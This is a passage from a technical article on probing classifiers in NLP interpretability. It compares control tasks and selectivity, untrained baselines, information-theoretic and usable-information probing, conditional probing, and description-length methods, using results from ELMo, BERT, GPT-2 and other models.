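Peters and colleagues had trained linear classifiers on ELMo and got 97.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging from the first context layer and 96.8% from the second. They concluded that the lower layer represents syntax better.

Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison using control tasks. They also included an untrained baseline, a network with random weights that processed ELMo's context-free word vectors. The network's activations mix information from neighboring words, but it has learned nothing about how words combine. The results for part of speech were as follows.

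| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than layer 2, but layer 2 is 5.4 points more selective. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control accuracies of 71.2% for layer 1 and 65.2% for layer 2, so the probe could identify words more easily from layer 1, which makes sense because layer 1 is closer to the input. Knowing the word also helps a lot with the real task, because most words usually have the same tag each time they appear. Layer 1 might therefore be slightly more accurate because it makes words easier to identify, and not because it represents part of speech better.

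The untrained network is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on accuracy alone. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1% on it and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, which would suggest that training added nothing about part of speech to layer 2. But the linear probe was 10.8 points more selective on layer 2 than on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang argued that because word identity is harder to get from layer 2, a probe that reaches the same accuracy there must be using something the network learned.

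Earlier tests of an untrained network support their argument. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that an untrained network was only about three points behind their best language model on part-of-speech tagging when the probe had all the labeled data. With 1% of the data, the untrained network's best context layer fell to 74.5%, while the best language model still reached 94.8%. Giving each word its most frequent tag scored 81.8%. Probes trained to identify neighboring words worked better on the untrained network than on any trained one. This suggests that with enough data, a probe on random activations succeeds by memorizing combinations of words.

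The near tie is also specific to part of speech. On dependency edges, the bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network, 89.7% on layer 1 and 84.5% on layer 2. Even the probe with a hidden layer reached only 86.5% on the untrained network, compared with 92.5% on layer 1 and 89.5% on layer 2. A word's parent depends on the rest of the sentence much more than its part of speech does, so memorizing words helps less. Layer 2 was not clearly more selective here either. The bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2, although the paper describes layer 2 as more selective with every probe.

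Low control accuracy on layer 2 is consistent with the word-identity explanation but doesn't prove it, and the blog post says the result "merely reopens the question". Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues answered that question in *Conditional probing* (2021). They gave a linear probe ELMo's context-free word vector together with the activation from layer 1 or layer 2, so that neither layer could gain from making the word easier to identify. They then subtracted the performance of a probe that had only the word vector.

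They measured performance by how many bits the probe reduced uncertainty about the label. Without the word vector, layer 1 added 0.20 bits about fine-grained part of speech and layer 2 added 0.16. With the word vector, the figures were 0.21 and 0.20, so most of layer 1's lead had come from easier access to the word. For the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, most of the lead remained, going from 0.99 against 0.81 bits to 1.00 against 0.87, so layer 1 seems to make this kind of syntax easier to read.

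### What Hewitt and Liang recommended

Hewitt and Liang wanted researchers to report selectivity alongside accuracy, as a complement to untrained baselines. Untrained baselines measure what a probe can achieve without the network's training, while control tasks measure how much the probe can memorize from the trained network's activations. They found that all the probes, including linear ones, were needlessly large at their default settings. For researchers who want a selective probe, they favored linear and bilinear ones, which were the most selective even after tuning and didn't require a search for the right settings.

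Hewitt and Liang did not rule out multi-layer probes. The most accurate of the dependency probes they had tuned for selectivity had two hidden layers and scored 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for the bilinear probe. They took this as a sign that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and said that a researcher might reasonably use a multi-layer probe to extract it, while choosing its settings for selectivity. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the tuned probe with one hidden layer scored 90.5%, below the bilinear probe, and the one with two hidden layers also got 89.8% of the control task's random attachments right.

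## What selectivity penalizes, and controls for modern language models

Within a year of Hewitt and Liang's paper, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejected its advice. It mainly argues that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, because that probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. It also makes four objections to control tasks and selectivity, which matter even to readers who don't accept the main argument.

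### Four objections and the replies to them

The first objection is that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves a control task best, which makes the task relatively trivial and unlike natural language. Hewitt and Liang could reply that they intended this. A control task measures how closely a probe can match a lookup table from the activation alone, and in 2019 the multi-layer probe came much closer than the linear one.

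The paper also objects that a control task removes ambiguity, since a word like "love" gets the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb. This is unavoidable because a control task must be structured and random. These requirements also mean that the task detects only probes that memorize individual words, not those that memorize pairs of neighboring words or compute an XOR. This limitation matters less for part of speech than for most properties because, by the 2020 paper's own estimates, knowing only the word itself removes about 82% of the uncertainty about its part of speech in English.

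The paper then asks, "But why should we punish memorization?" Knowing a language is partly a matter of having memorized its words, and maximizing selectivity favors probes that memorize poorly. But selectivity penalizes memorization by the probe, not by the network. If the network has learned that "dogs" is a noun and marks it the way it marks other nouns, a very selective probe can read that. The objection is stronger if the network stores some fact separately for each word, with no common pattern, because only a probe that can treat thousands of words individually could read such facts, and it would have low selectivity.

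The paper's last objection concerns the two cases in which Hewitt and Liang thought a multi-layer probe was misleading. In one, it tended to tag company names like "Dataproducts" as plural. The paper argues that the multi-layer probe made fewer mistakes overall, so it should mislead researchers less often. But accuracy measures a probe's agreement with the human annotators, not with the network. If the network confuses two kinds of words, a faithful probe will confuse them too, and a probe that learned to correct the mistake will be more accurate but less faithful. The difference in accuracy was also only 0.1 points. However, Hewitt and Liang had no independent evidence of what ELMo represents about company names, so they couldn't show that the linear probe was the faithful one.

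In the other case, ELMo's second layer and an untrained network nearly tied with a multi-layer probe but not with a linear one. The paper argues that the linear result shows only that the information is "perhaps more accessible" in ELMo. Hewitt and Liang can accept this, since they cared about accessibility. A stronger probe would probably not restore the difference, because with enough data it could learn the task from either network. The paper ends by calling for a more rigorous definition of ease of extraction, so the two sides disagree less about the facts than about what a probe should measure.

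### A case where two controls disagree

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tried to avoid the problem by not using a separate classifier. They put a trainable prefix of 200 vectors before a sentence, repeated the word to be tagged at the end, and had the language model GPT-2 predict the word's tag as the next token. They trained only the prefix. They compared this prompt-based probe with a linear probe and a multi-layer one, using both GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. They also ran a control task that assigned a random tag to each distinct word. The part-of-speech results, in percent, were as follows.

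| Probe | GPT-2: real task | GPT-2: control task | GPT-2: selectivity | Random weights: real task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| Multi-layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

The prompt ranks worst of the three probes on selectivity but best when they are tested on a network with random weights. A low score is better in that test, and the prompt scores barely more than the 12.6% it would get by always guessing the most common tag. The same happened on four other tasks, such as labeling named entities. This suggests that the prompt learns almost nothing by itself.

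Li and colleagues blamed an assumption behind control tasks. Because the labels are random, researchers attribute all of the control accuracy to the probe, but it also depends on the representation. When the network had random weights, control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for the prompt, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the multi-layer probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear one. It should have stayed the same if it came from the probe alone.

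They are right about this, but selectivity needs only a weaker assumption, that the network cannot have learned the control tags. This is as true of GPT-2 as of ELMo. Hewitt and Liang themselves relied on a difference in control accuracy between two layers of ELMo. GPT-2 makes it easy to tell words apart, and the prefix learned which arbitrary tag belongs to each, so the prefix can evidently learn a great deal that GPT-2 had not learned.

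The result with random weights is compatible with this. The prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, so it can do little when those layers are random. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation, comparing the prefix to small modules that steer a trained model as it runs, but they say the question needs further study. The low score with random weights shows that the prefix needs a trained network, but not that it only reads what the trained network already represents.

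The comparison between the other two probes is also flawed, because the linear probe used only GPT-2's last layer, while the multi-layer probe used a learned mixture of all twelve. Some of the 4.4-point difference between them may come from their inputs rather than from the multi-layer probe's hidden layers.

### Random labels for each example

Some recent work uses "selectivity" for a different measurement. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply the brackets in a sequence are nested, and then trained linear probes to read the answer from each layer. For the control, Jiang gave each sequence the labels of another sequence. The real probes reached 100% accuracy, while average control accuracy for nesting depth stayed between 24.15% and 24.32%, close to the 24.23% expected from guessing by position in the sequence alone.

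Nesting depth is partly predictable from position. For example, a sequence always starts at depth one. Exchanging whole sequences of labels preserves this pattern, so this control measures how much of a probe's accuracy position could explain. It would also expose some experimental mistakes, such as test labels leaking into the training data.

A control that draws a new random tag for every token can't measure memorization, because it lacks the structure that Hewitt and Liang required. Even a probe with a million hidden units would score about 24% on new sequences. Selectivity is then accuracy minus a constant, so it ranks probes exactly as accuracy does. If Hewitt and Liang had used this control, the selectivity of their multi-layer part-of-speech probe would have been 0.1 points above that of their linear probe, instead of 21.5 points below.

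The November 2026 review by Barez and colleagues defines a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". It doesn't mention word types, so the definition allows either version. The review recommends that researchers report such baselines, and it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference fails when every example gets a new label, because any accurate probe will then be highly selective. Neither Jiang nor the review raises this problem, but it follows from how the labels are drawn.

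To measure memorization, a researcher has to attach the random labels to something that occurs in both the training and test data. For single words, that is the word type. For statements about cities, the researcher could give each city a random label and test the probe on new statements about the same cities.

### Word-level control tasks on modern models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) used control tasks of the original kind on 25 language models, from the early model BERT to Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to ("walk" for "walked"). The multi-layer probe had one hidden layer of 64 units. For the control, they gave each distinct word form a random label.

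Averaging their results for the 19 models they tested on English, at the middle layer of each, gives these percentages:

| Property | Probe | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Linear | 96.8 | 53.0 |
| Inflection | One hidden layer | 96.8 | 45.4 |
| Lexeme | Linear | 73.3 | 13.9 |
| Lexeme | One hidden layer | 82.9 | 9.2 |

Li and Subramani define the linear separability gap as the multi-layer probe's selectivity minus the linear probe's. The gap is −7.6 points for inflection and −4.7 for lexemes, so the linear probe is more selective on both. It is also negative on average at early, middle and late layers. They conclude that extra capacity tends to capture spurious correlations instead of linguistic structure.

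For inflection, as Hewitt and Liang found on ELMo, the hidden layer made the probe better at memorizing but no better at the real task. However, the linear probe was already close to 100% accuracy, so the multi-layer probe had almost no room to improve, and any gain on the control task was bound to make the gap negative. The result shows that the hidden layer was unnecessary, but not that the multi-layer probe relied on memorization when it predicted real inflections.

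The lexeme results are harder to interpret. A hidden layer raised accuracy by 9.6 points on the real task and by about 14 on the control task, so some of the improvement could be genuine. Predicting a lexeme is also very close to looking up a word in a table, which is what the control task tests. This is especially clear in Chinese, where words hardly change form. Nearly every lexeme has a single form, so learning a form's lexeme is much like learning an arbitrary label for it. A linear probe a quarter of the way through Qwen2.5-7B identified Chinese lexemes with 98.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 0.0.

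Li and Subramani take low lexeme selectivity to mean that the accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. But selectivity would probably be near zero in Chinese however well the model represented Chinese words. The objection about memorization is right in this case, because when a property consists of one fact per word, selectivity can't show whether the probe reads the property from the representation or memorizes it.

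The gap wasn't always negative. In Turkish, it was positive for several models, especially for lexemes. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the multi-layer probe for English inflection was more selective than the linear one at the middle layer (64.7 versus 58.9). That may reflect a problem with training the multi-layer probe. At the start of the same model, its accuracy was only 66.6%, compared with 91.3% for the linear probe, and adding a hidden layer shouldn't normally make a probe so much worse.

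### Changing the network or its input

Control tasks change the labels. Other controls keep the real labels and change what the probe reads.

Researchers who use an untrained network as a baseline differ in how much of it they randomize. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, and a multi-layer probe for part of speech scored 97.1% on their baseline. Li and colleagues randomized all of GPT-2's weights, and a multi-layer probe for the same task scored 47.9%. The experiments differed in other ways too, but only comparing a trained network with the first kind of baseline can show what it learned about context. Comparing it with a fully random network tests whether training had any effect, which is a much easier test to pass.

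Another option is to train the same kind of probe on word counts from the text. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, did this with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They wrote captions from labeled images and then changed one word in each, such as "on" to "beneath". They trained a linear probe on CLIP's vectors for the original captions and tested whether it predicted the new relation for the changed ones. Probes scored 7.0 points above chance with CLIP's vectors and 37.2 points above chance with word counts. For colors, the scores were much closer, at 31.2 and 33.2.

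CLIP's 7.0 points were reliably above chance, so without the word counts for comparison, a researcher might have concluded that the vector represents spatial relations reasonably well. A probe with two hidden layers raised the score only from 6.6 to 8.6 on one split of the data. The relation was still easy to read elsewhere in the network. A probe on the tokens of the relation word itself scored 93.0 points above chance, out of a possible 93.8. Much of the loss came from encoding several sentences in one vector. With only the changed sentence, CLIP reached 48.7 points, though word counts reached 93.8.

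Word counts are also a good way to check whether a test requires more than words. Garg and Shani swapped the two objects in a caption, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat", which leaves the counts unchanged. A probe on word counts therefore performs at chance, while a probe on CLIP's vectors distinguished the two versions 57.4% of the time. Some of that small advantage may come from plausibility, since cups are on tables more often than tables are on cups.

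Jiang built a stricter test of this kind. The probe had to identify which of two types the innermost open bracket was. Knowing the current bracket or the position gave no advantage, but counting the brackets so far gave 75.5% accuracy. Jiang therefore selected test cases in which a probe using only the counts and the last four brackets would score exactly 50%. On these cases, a linear probe on the third of four layers scored 96.1% for networks trained to predict the bracket type and 54.3% for networks trained to predict only the nesting depth. Both groups of networks had the same design and inputs, so neither the inputs nor the probe can explain the difference. The difference remained when the probe was given a hidden layer.

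The most direct check for memorized words is to test a probe on words absent from its training data, as Conneau and colleagues did with verbs in their tense task. A lookup table has no entries for these words, so high accuracy must come from something they share with the training words. Words that happen to be missing from the training data are mostly rare, and the network may represent them poorly, so it is better to hold out a random sample of word types that includes common ones. Even then, the probe may be using spelling information in the network's word vectors, such as an "-ed" ending, or combining several features itself.

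## The information-theoretic argument for the strongest probe

Researchers often speak loosely of how much information a representation holds about a property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, the 2020 paper that objected to control tasks, defines this information as mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It proposes that the purpose of probing is to estimate this quantity, and therefore advises using the strongest probe.

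### Entropy, mutual information and the bound

Let T be the property, such as a word's part of speech, and let R be the network's activation for that word. The entropy of T is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at R:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the possible labels, and p(t) is how often label t occurs. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If 16 tags were equally common, the entropy would be 4 bits. In the paper's English corpus it is 3.61 bits, because some tags are more common than others.

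The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R and can make perfect use of it. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, because that would require the true probability of every label given every activation. A probe provides an approximation, q(t|r). Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q for the correct label, and it splits into two parts:

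cross-entropy = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q)

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never below H(T|R), and

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

For example, suppose that both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally common and that R determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.15 bits, which shows that R holds at least 0.85 bits. A probe that gives it 0.99 raises the bound to 0.99 bits. No probe can overestimate the mutual information, so the one with the lowest cross-entropy gives the closest estimate. The paper concludes that Hewitt and Liang's question, whether a representation encodes structure or the probe just learned the task, is a false dichotomy.

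This part of the argument is sound. A probe of any capacity cannot predict labels from activations that carry no information about them. Even a probe that memorizes thousands of words has to recognize each word from its activation. However, the bound holds only when cross-entropy is measured on new examples, since a large enough probe can bring its cross-entropy on the training data close to zero. The bound also depends on cross-entropy rather than accuracy, so a probe that is usually right but very confident when it is wrong can give a worse bound than a less accurate but more cautious probe.

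### Why every lossless representation holds the same amount

The data-processing inequality says that computing something from R cannot add information about T:

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

The 2020 paper applies this twice to BERT, a language model that reads the words on both sides of each position. BERT computes its activations from the sentence S, so they contain at most as much information about T as S does. If every sentence gets different activations, some function can recover the sentence from them, so S also contains at most as much information about T as they do. Under that assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

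The paper assumes that different sentences produce different activations, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, which makes a match vanishingly unlikely. This ignores the limited precision of numbers in a computer. But Nikolaou and colleagues, who proved a similar result for left-to-right models, found no identical final-layer activations in three such models, even after cutting the precision of the weights to 4 bits.

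The same reasoning applies to a network with random weights. Hewitt and colleagues give a simpler example, in which each sentence gets its own whole number. That number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation. Therefore, as long as no information is lost, mutual information cannot show what training added or in which layer a property becomes easy to read.

The 2020 paper accepts this, saying that a perfect probe would provide insights about language and not about the representations. This undermines its advice to choose the strongest probe, because a stronger probe brings the estimate closer to a number that does not depend on the network.

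### Control functions and gain

In place of control tasks, the paper offers control functions, which keep the real labels and discard part of the representation. Its control functions map each activation to the word it came from and then to a fixed vector for that word, so nothing about the rest of the sentence remains. The gain is the information lost in this step:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

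If the probes are perfect and each word has a different vector, the gain is the amount of information the sentence adds about the property beyond what the word itself provides. The data-processing inequality implies that the gain cannot be negative.

The paper estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. The main control was fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 multi-layer probes with randomly chosen settings, picked the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and measured its cross-entropy on test data. The table shows the results in bits. The last column is for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, and the other columns are for part of speech.

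| Language | Training words | H(T) | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Gain | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
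| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

(Some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference between the two columns because of rounding.)

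For part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and the gain in English was 4.4% of H(T). For dependency labels, BERT did better in all eleven, with the largest gain, 12.2%, in English. The paper concludes that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline.

These percentages make BERT's contribution look smaller than it is, because they are shares of the total entropy, and the word alone accounts for most of that entropy. In English, fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, and BERT removed about 41% of it. Accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, which halved the probe's errors. For dependency labels, BERT removed 55% of the uncertainty fastText left, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

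### Where the negative gains come from

Six of the estimated gains for part of speech are negative, although the true gain can't be. The reason is that the estimate contains the errors of two probes:

estimated gain = true gain + KL of the fastText probe − KL of the BERT probe

For Turkish, the estimated gain is −0.13 bits. The true gain and the fastText probe's divergence are both at least zero, so, sampling error aside, the BERT probe must have missed at least 0.13 bits of information available in BERT's representations. That is more than a third of the 0.36 bits of uncertainty the probe left.

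The paper attributes the negative gains to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set. The number of training words doesn't fully explain them, since the gain was positive in Marathi with about 3,000 words and negative in Finnish with more than 160,000. FastText builds its vectors partly from pieces of each word's spelling, which may help in languages like Finnish and Turkish, where word endings carry much of the grammar.

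The positive gains are not reliable bounds either. McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that each cross-entropy is an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between two cross-entropies is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A better BERT probe raises the estimated gain and a better fastText probe lowers it, so improving only one of them can make the estimate less accurate.

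### Two causes of a low cross-entropy

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang by rearranging the same equation:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

A low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information or from a low divergence. Zhu and Rudzicz match the first to Hewitt and Liang's explanation that the representation is rich, and the second to their explanation that the probe has learned the task. They conclude that the dichotomy is valid.

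This does not fully answer the 2020 paper, because a low divergence means only that the probe extracts nearly everything R holds about T, and it cannot make R look more informative than it is. But the equation supports Hewitt and Liang in another way. If two representations both lose no information, I(T;R) is the same for both, so any difference in cross-entropy comes from the divergence. The divergence, which the 2020 paper treats as estimation error, is then the only term that depends on how the network arranges its information.

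Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity and gain are equivalent ways to choose a probe, up to irrelevant terms. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation and that the control function removes all information about the property. Neither assumption holds for the original methods. Hewitt and Liang's control labels depend on the word, which the activation reveals, and fastText vectors keep most of the information about part of speech.

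Their experiments don't show much agreement either. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria. In their preprint, the rank correlation was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Correlations between accuracy-based and cross-entropy-based versions of the same criterion were similar (0.06 to 0.18). They took this similarity as a sign of strong agreement, and the published abstract says that the criteria "highly agree", but a more natural reading is that none of these rankings agree well. Under both criteria, the smallest probes were not always best. Without weight decay, probes with one hidden layer of 40 units did better than linear ones.

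### Information that a limited probe can use

The 2020 paper mentions one earlier work that might supply the definition of ease of extraction it called for. In that work, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced Shannon's unlimited observer with one who can use only certain predictors. They call the set of allowed predictors V. Two quantities then take the place of the ordinary entropies:

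- H_V(T|R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach when it reads R.
- H_V(T) is the lowest that any predictor in V can reach without reading R.

The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

Usable information is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and the information a linear probe can use if V contains only linear probes. It is never negative, because the definition requires that predictors be free to ignore R.

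XOR shows how much the choice of V matters. Let a and b be independent features that are each on half the time, and let T be a XOR b, so H(T) is 1 bit. R consists of a and b, so the mutual information between R and T is also 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a score s for each of the four cases, and a higher score means a higher probability that T is true. Because the score is a weighted sum plus a constant, the scores satisfy

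s₀₀ + s₁₁ = s₀₁ + s₁₀

The loss is log₂(1 + eˢ) when T is false and log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) when it is true. The function log₂(1 + eˣ) is convex, so its average over several values of x is at least its value at the average x. The four values of x are s₀₀, s₁₁, −s₀₁ and −s₁₀, which add up to zero. The average loss is therefore at least log₂(1 + e⁰), or 1 bit. A probe that does not use R can achieve the same loss, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. A linear probe can still be right in three of the four cases, but its loss on the fourth cancels any gain from the other three.

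A probe with two hidden units can compute XOR exactly, and multiplying its score by a large enough number brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The usable information for multi-layer probes is therefore 1 bit.

Now suppose that a layer adds the product ab to its activation. The mutual information stays at 1 bit, but the linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, even though it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages, which hold the same information about a topic as the plain text but are practically useless to a reader without the key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar limit on the observer's computation to explain how a game-playing program like AlphaZero can learn so much from a few simple rules and no human games.

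Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, provided that V is not too complex. By contrast, the variance of some estimators of mutual information grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, tested three other kinds of estimator on synthetic data as high-dimensional as the representations of two protein language models. All three gave stable estimates that were too low. These problems are less severe in the part-of-speech experiments because T has so few possible values, but the experiments cannot show how far a probe is from the best possible one.

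The drawback is that usable information depends on the choice of V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two representations can look different to a limited observer and identical to a more powerful one. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the estimate also assumes the training and test data come from the same distribution. But under this definition, a linear probe and a multi-layer probe measure different quantities, so the stronger one isn't automatically the better choice.

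### Giving the baseline to the probe

Hewitt and colleagues answered the 2020 paper, writing that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They also found a flaw in how it measured gain. With perfect probes, the gain is what R adds to the word vector B, because R already contains everything in B. But it may be hard for a real probe to recover B from R. Subtracting B's score from R's therefore penalizes R for any information that is harder to extract from R than from B.

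In the extreme case, a representation might encode only what context reveals about part of speech. It would be very informative about ambiguous words like "love" but uninformative about words that always have the same tag. Most words are unambiguous, so it would score far below the word vector and its gain would be negative.

Conditional probing, the method Hewitt and colleagues used on ELMo's two layers, avoids this by giving B to both probes:

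- Ordinary comparison: score(R) − score(B)
- Conditional probing: score(B and R together) − score(B and zeros)

The zeros replace R in the second probe so that both probes have inputs of the same size. With cross-entropy as the score, the result estimates conditional V-information. Conditional V-information cannot be negative, because the probe can ignore R, but the estimate could be negative if the probe overfits. Applied to the Turkish data, this method would have shown what BERT adds to fastText, instead of whether BERT is easier to read than fastText.

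Conditional probing also changed the part-of-speech results for RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT with twelve layers. An ordinary comparison shows part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already available from the word vector declines, while the rest persists much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods showed the same pattern. All of these probes were linear, but Hewitt and colleagues deliberately did not say which probe family is correct. They treat the choice of family, V, as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property.

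### Limiting the data instead of the probe

A year after the 2020 paper, two of its authors revised its approach. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, write that it had failed to account adequately for the data a probe learns from. Mutual information assumes an observer who already knows the true probabilities. They replace this observer with one who starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a dataset d of N examples:

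I(R→T | d) = H(T | d) − H(T | R, d)

Both terms on the right are cross-entropies between the true distribution and the observer's current beliefs. The observer starts with the same beliefs about T whether or not it sees R, so the value is zero at N = 0. As N grows, the value approaches the mutual information if the observer's family of predictors includes the true distribution, and the V-information if it doesn't.

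Along the way, the information an observer gains can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are unrelated, but an observer believes that they match two-thirds of the time. Before seeing the first coin, the observer gives each side of the second a probability of one half, for a cross-entropy of 1 bit. After seeing it, the observer predicts the second coin less well, and the cross-entropy rises to about 1.08 bits.

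Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes with up to two hidden layers on datasets ranging from a single example to a whole treebank, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. With very little data, BERT and two related models gave negative values for dependency labels because the probes overfitted the models' long vectors, while fastText stayed positive. In English part-of-speech tagging, random word vectors slowly approached fastText as the data increased. This fits the theory. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so they have the same mutual information with its tag, but a probe needs more examples to learn the tags from random vectors.

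In this framework, a negative result is a legitimate finding about a given amount of data and does not require an impossible estimate of mutual information. Pimentel and Cotterell consider it arbitrary to study only linear probes, and prefer to limit what the observer knows about the task. Their results still depend on the choice of predictors and priors. In practice, they approximated the Bayesian observer with an ordinary probe and weight decay, so they measured a learning curve.

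### Choosing what the probe may compute

The strongest probe is the right choice for finding out whether information can be recovered at all, for example when privacy is at stake. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a system that stores activations is in effect storing the user's text. If a linear probe failed to recover that text, the failure would not show that the text is safe.

The strongest probe is a poor choice for finding out what information a network's later parts can use, because those parts can compute only certain functions. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the activations. For a final layer that computes weighted sums, this means a linear probe. Pimentel was also the first author of the 2020 argument, but the 2022 paper says that probing makes sense only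 with some limit on the probe.

Pimentel and colleagues tested the idea on attention heads, which score a pair of words by multiplying weighted sums of their activations. A probe of this form extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about an English sentence's dependency tree from BERT. A more restricted version, which used the same weights for both words, extracted only 23. Using only the restricted probe would therefore have underestimated how much information a head could extract. However, none of BERT's own heads produced attention patterns that closely resembled the trees, so the result does not establish whether BERT uses this information.

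## Measuring how much effort extraction takes

Usable information restricts which probes a researcher may use. Voita and Titov's 2020 method allows a probe of any size but penalizes the capacity the probe uses, which it measures in bits as part of the length of a message.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a network's activations for a set of words, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. This uniform code takes about 5,200 kilobits for the 950,028 training words of the Penn Treebank, which have 45 possible tags. If both sides have the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

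The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the sender has to convey it along with the labels. The description length is the total number of bits needed for both. If a probe had memorized every label, the labels would need almost no extra bits, but the probe itself would need many. The description length is therefore short only if a simple or quickly learned rule predicts the labels well.

### Paying for the weights

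In the variational code, the sender pays for the weights directly. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over the probe's weights. Training then finds a second distribution β that minimizes the total length:

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_θ∼β [Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, and the second is the average number needed to encode the labels when the weights θ come from β. A weight that needs a precise value takes many bits, while one that could take almost any value without hurting the predictions can stay close to the prior and takes almost none. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favors zeros, so training also removes hidden units that take more bits to encode than they save on the labels.

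### Paying for the learning

In the online code, the sender never transmits any weights. Sender and receiver agree on the probe's design, random seed and training procedure, and divide the data into blocks that end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. The sender transmits the first block with the uniform code. Both sides train a probe on it and get identical weights, so the sender can use that probe to encode the second block. They then train a probe on both blocks to encode the third, and so on:

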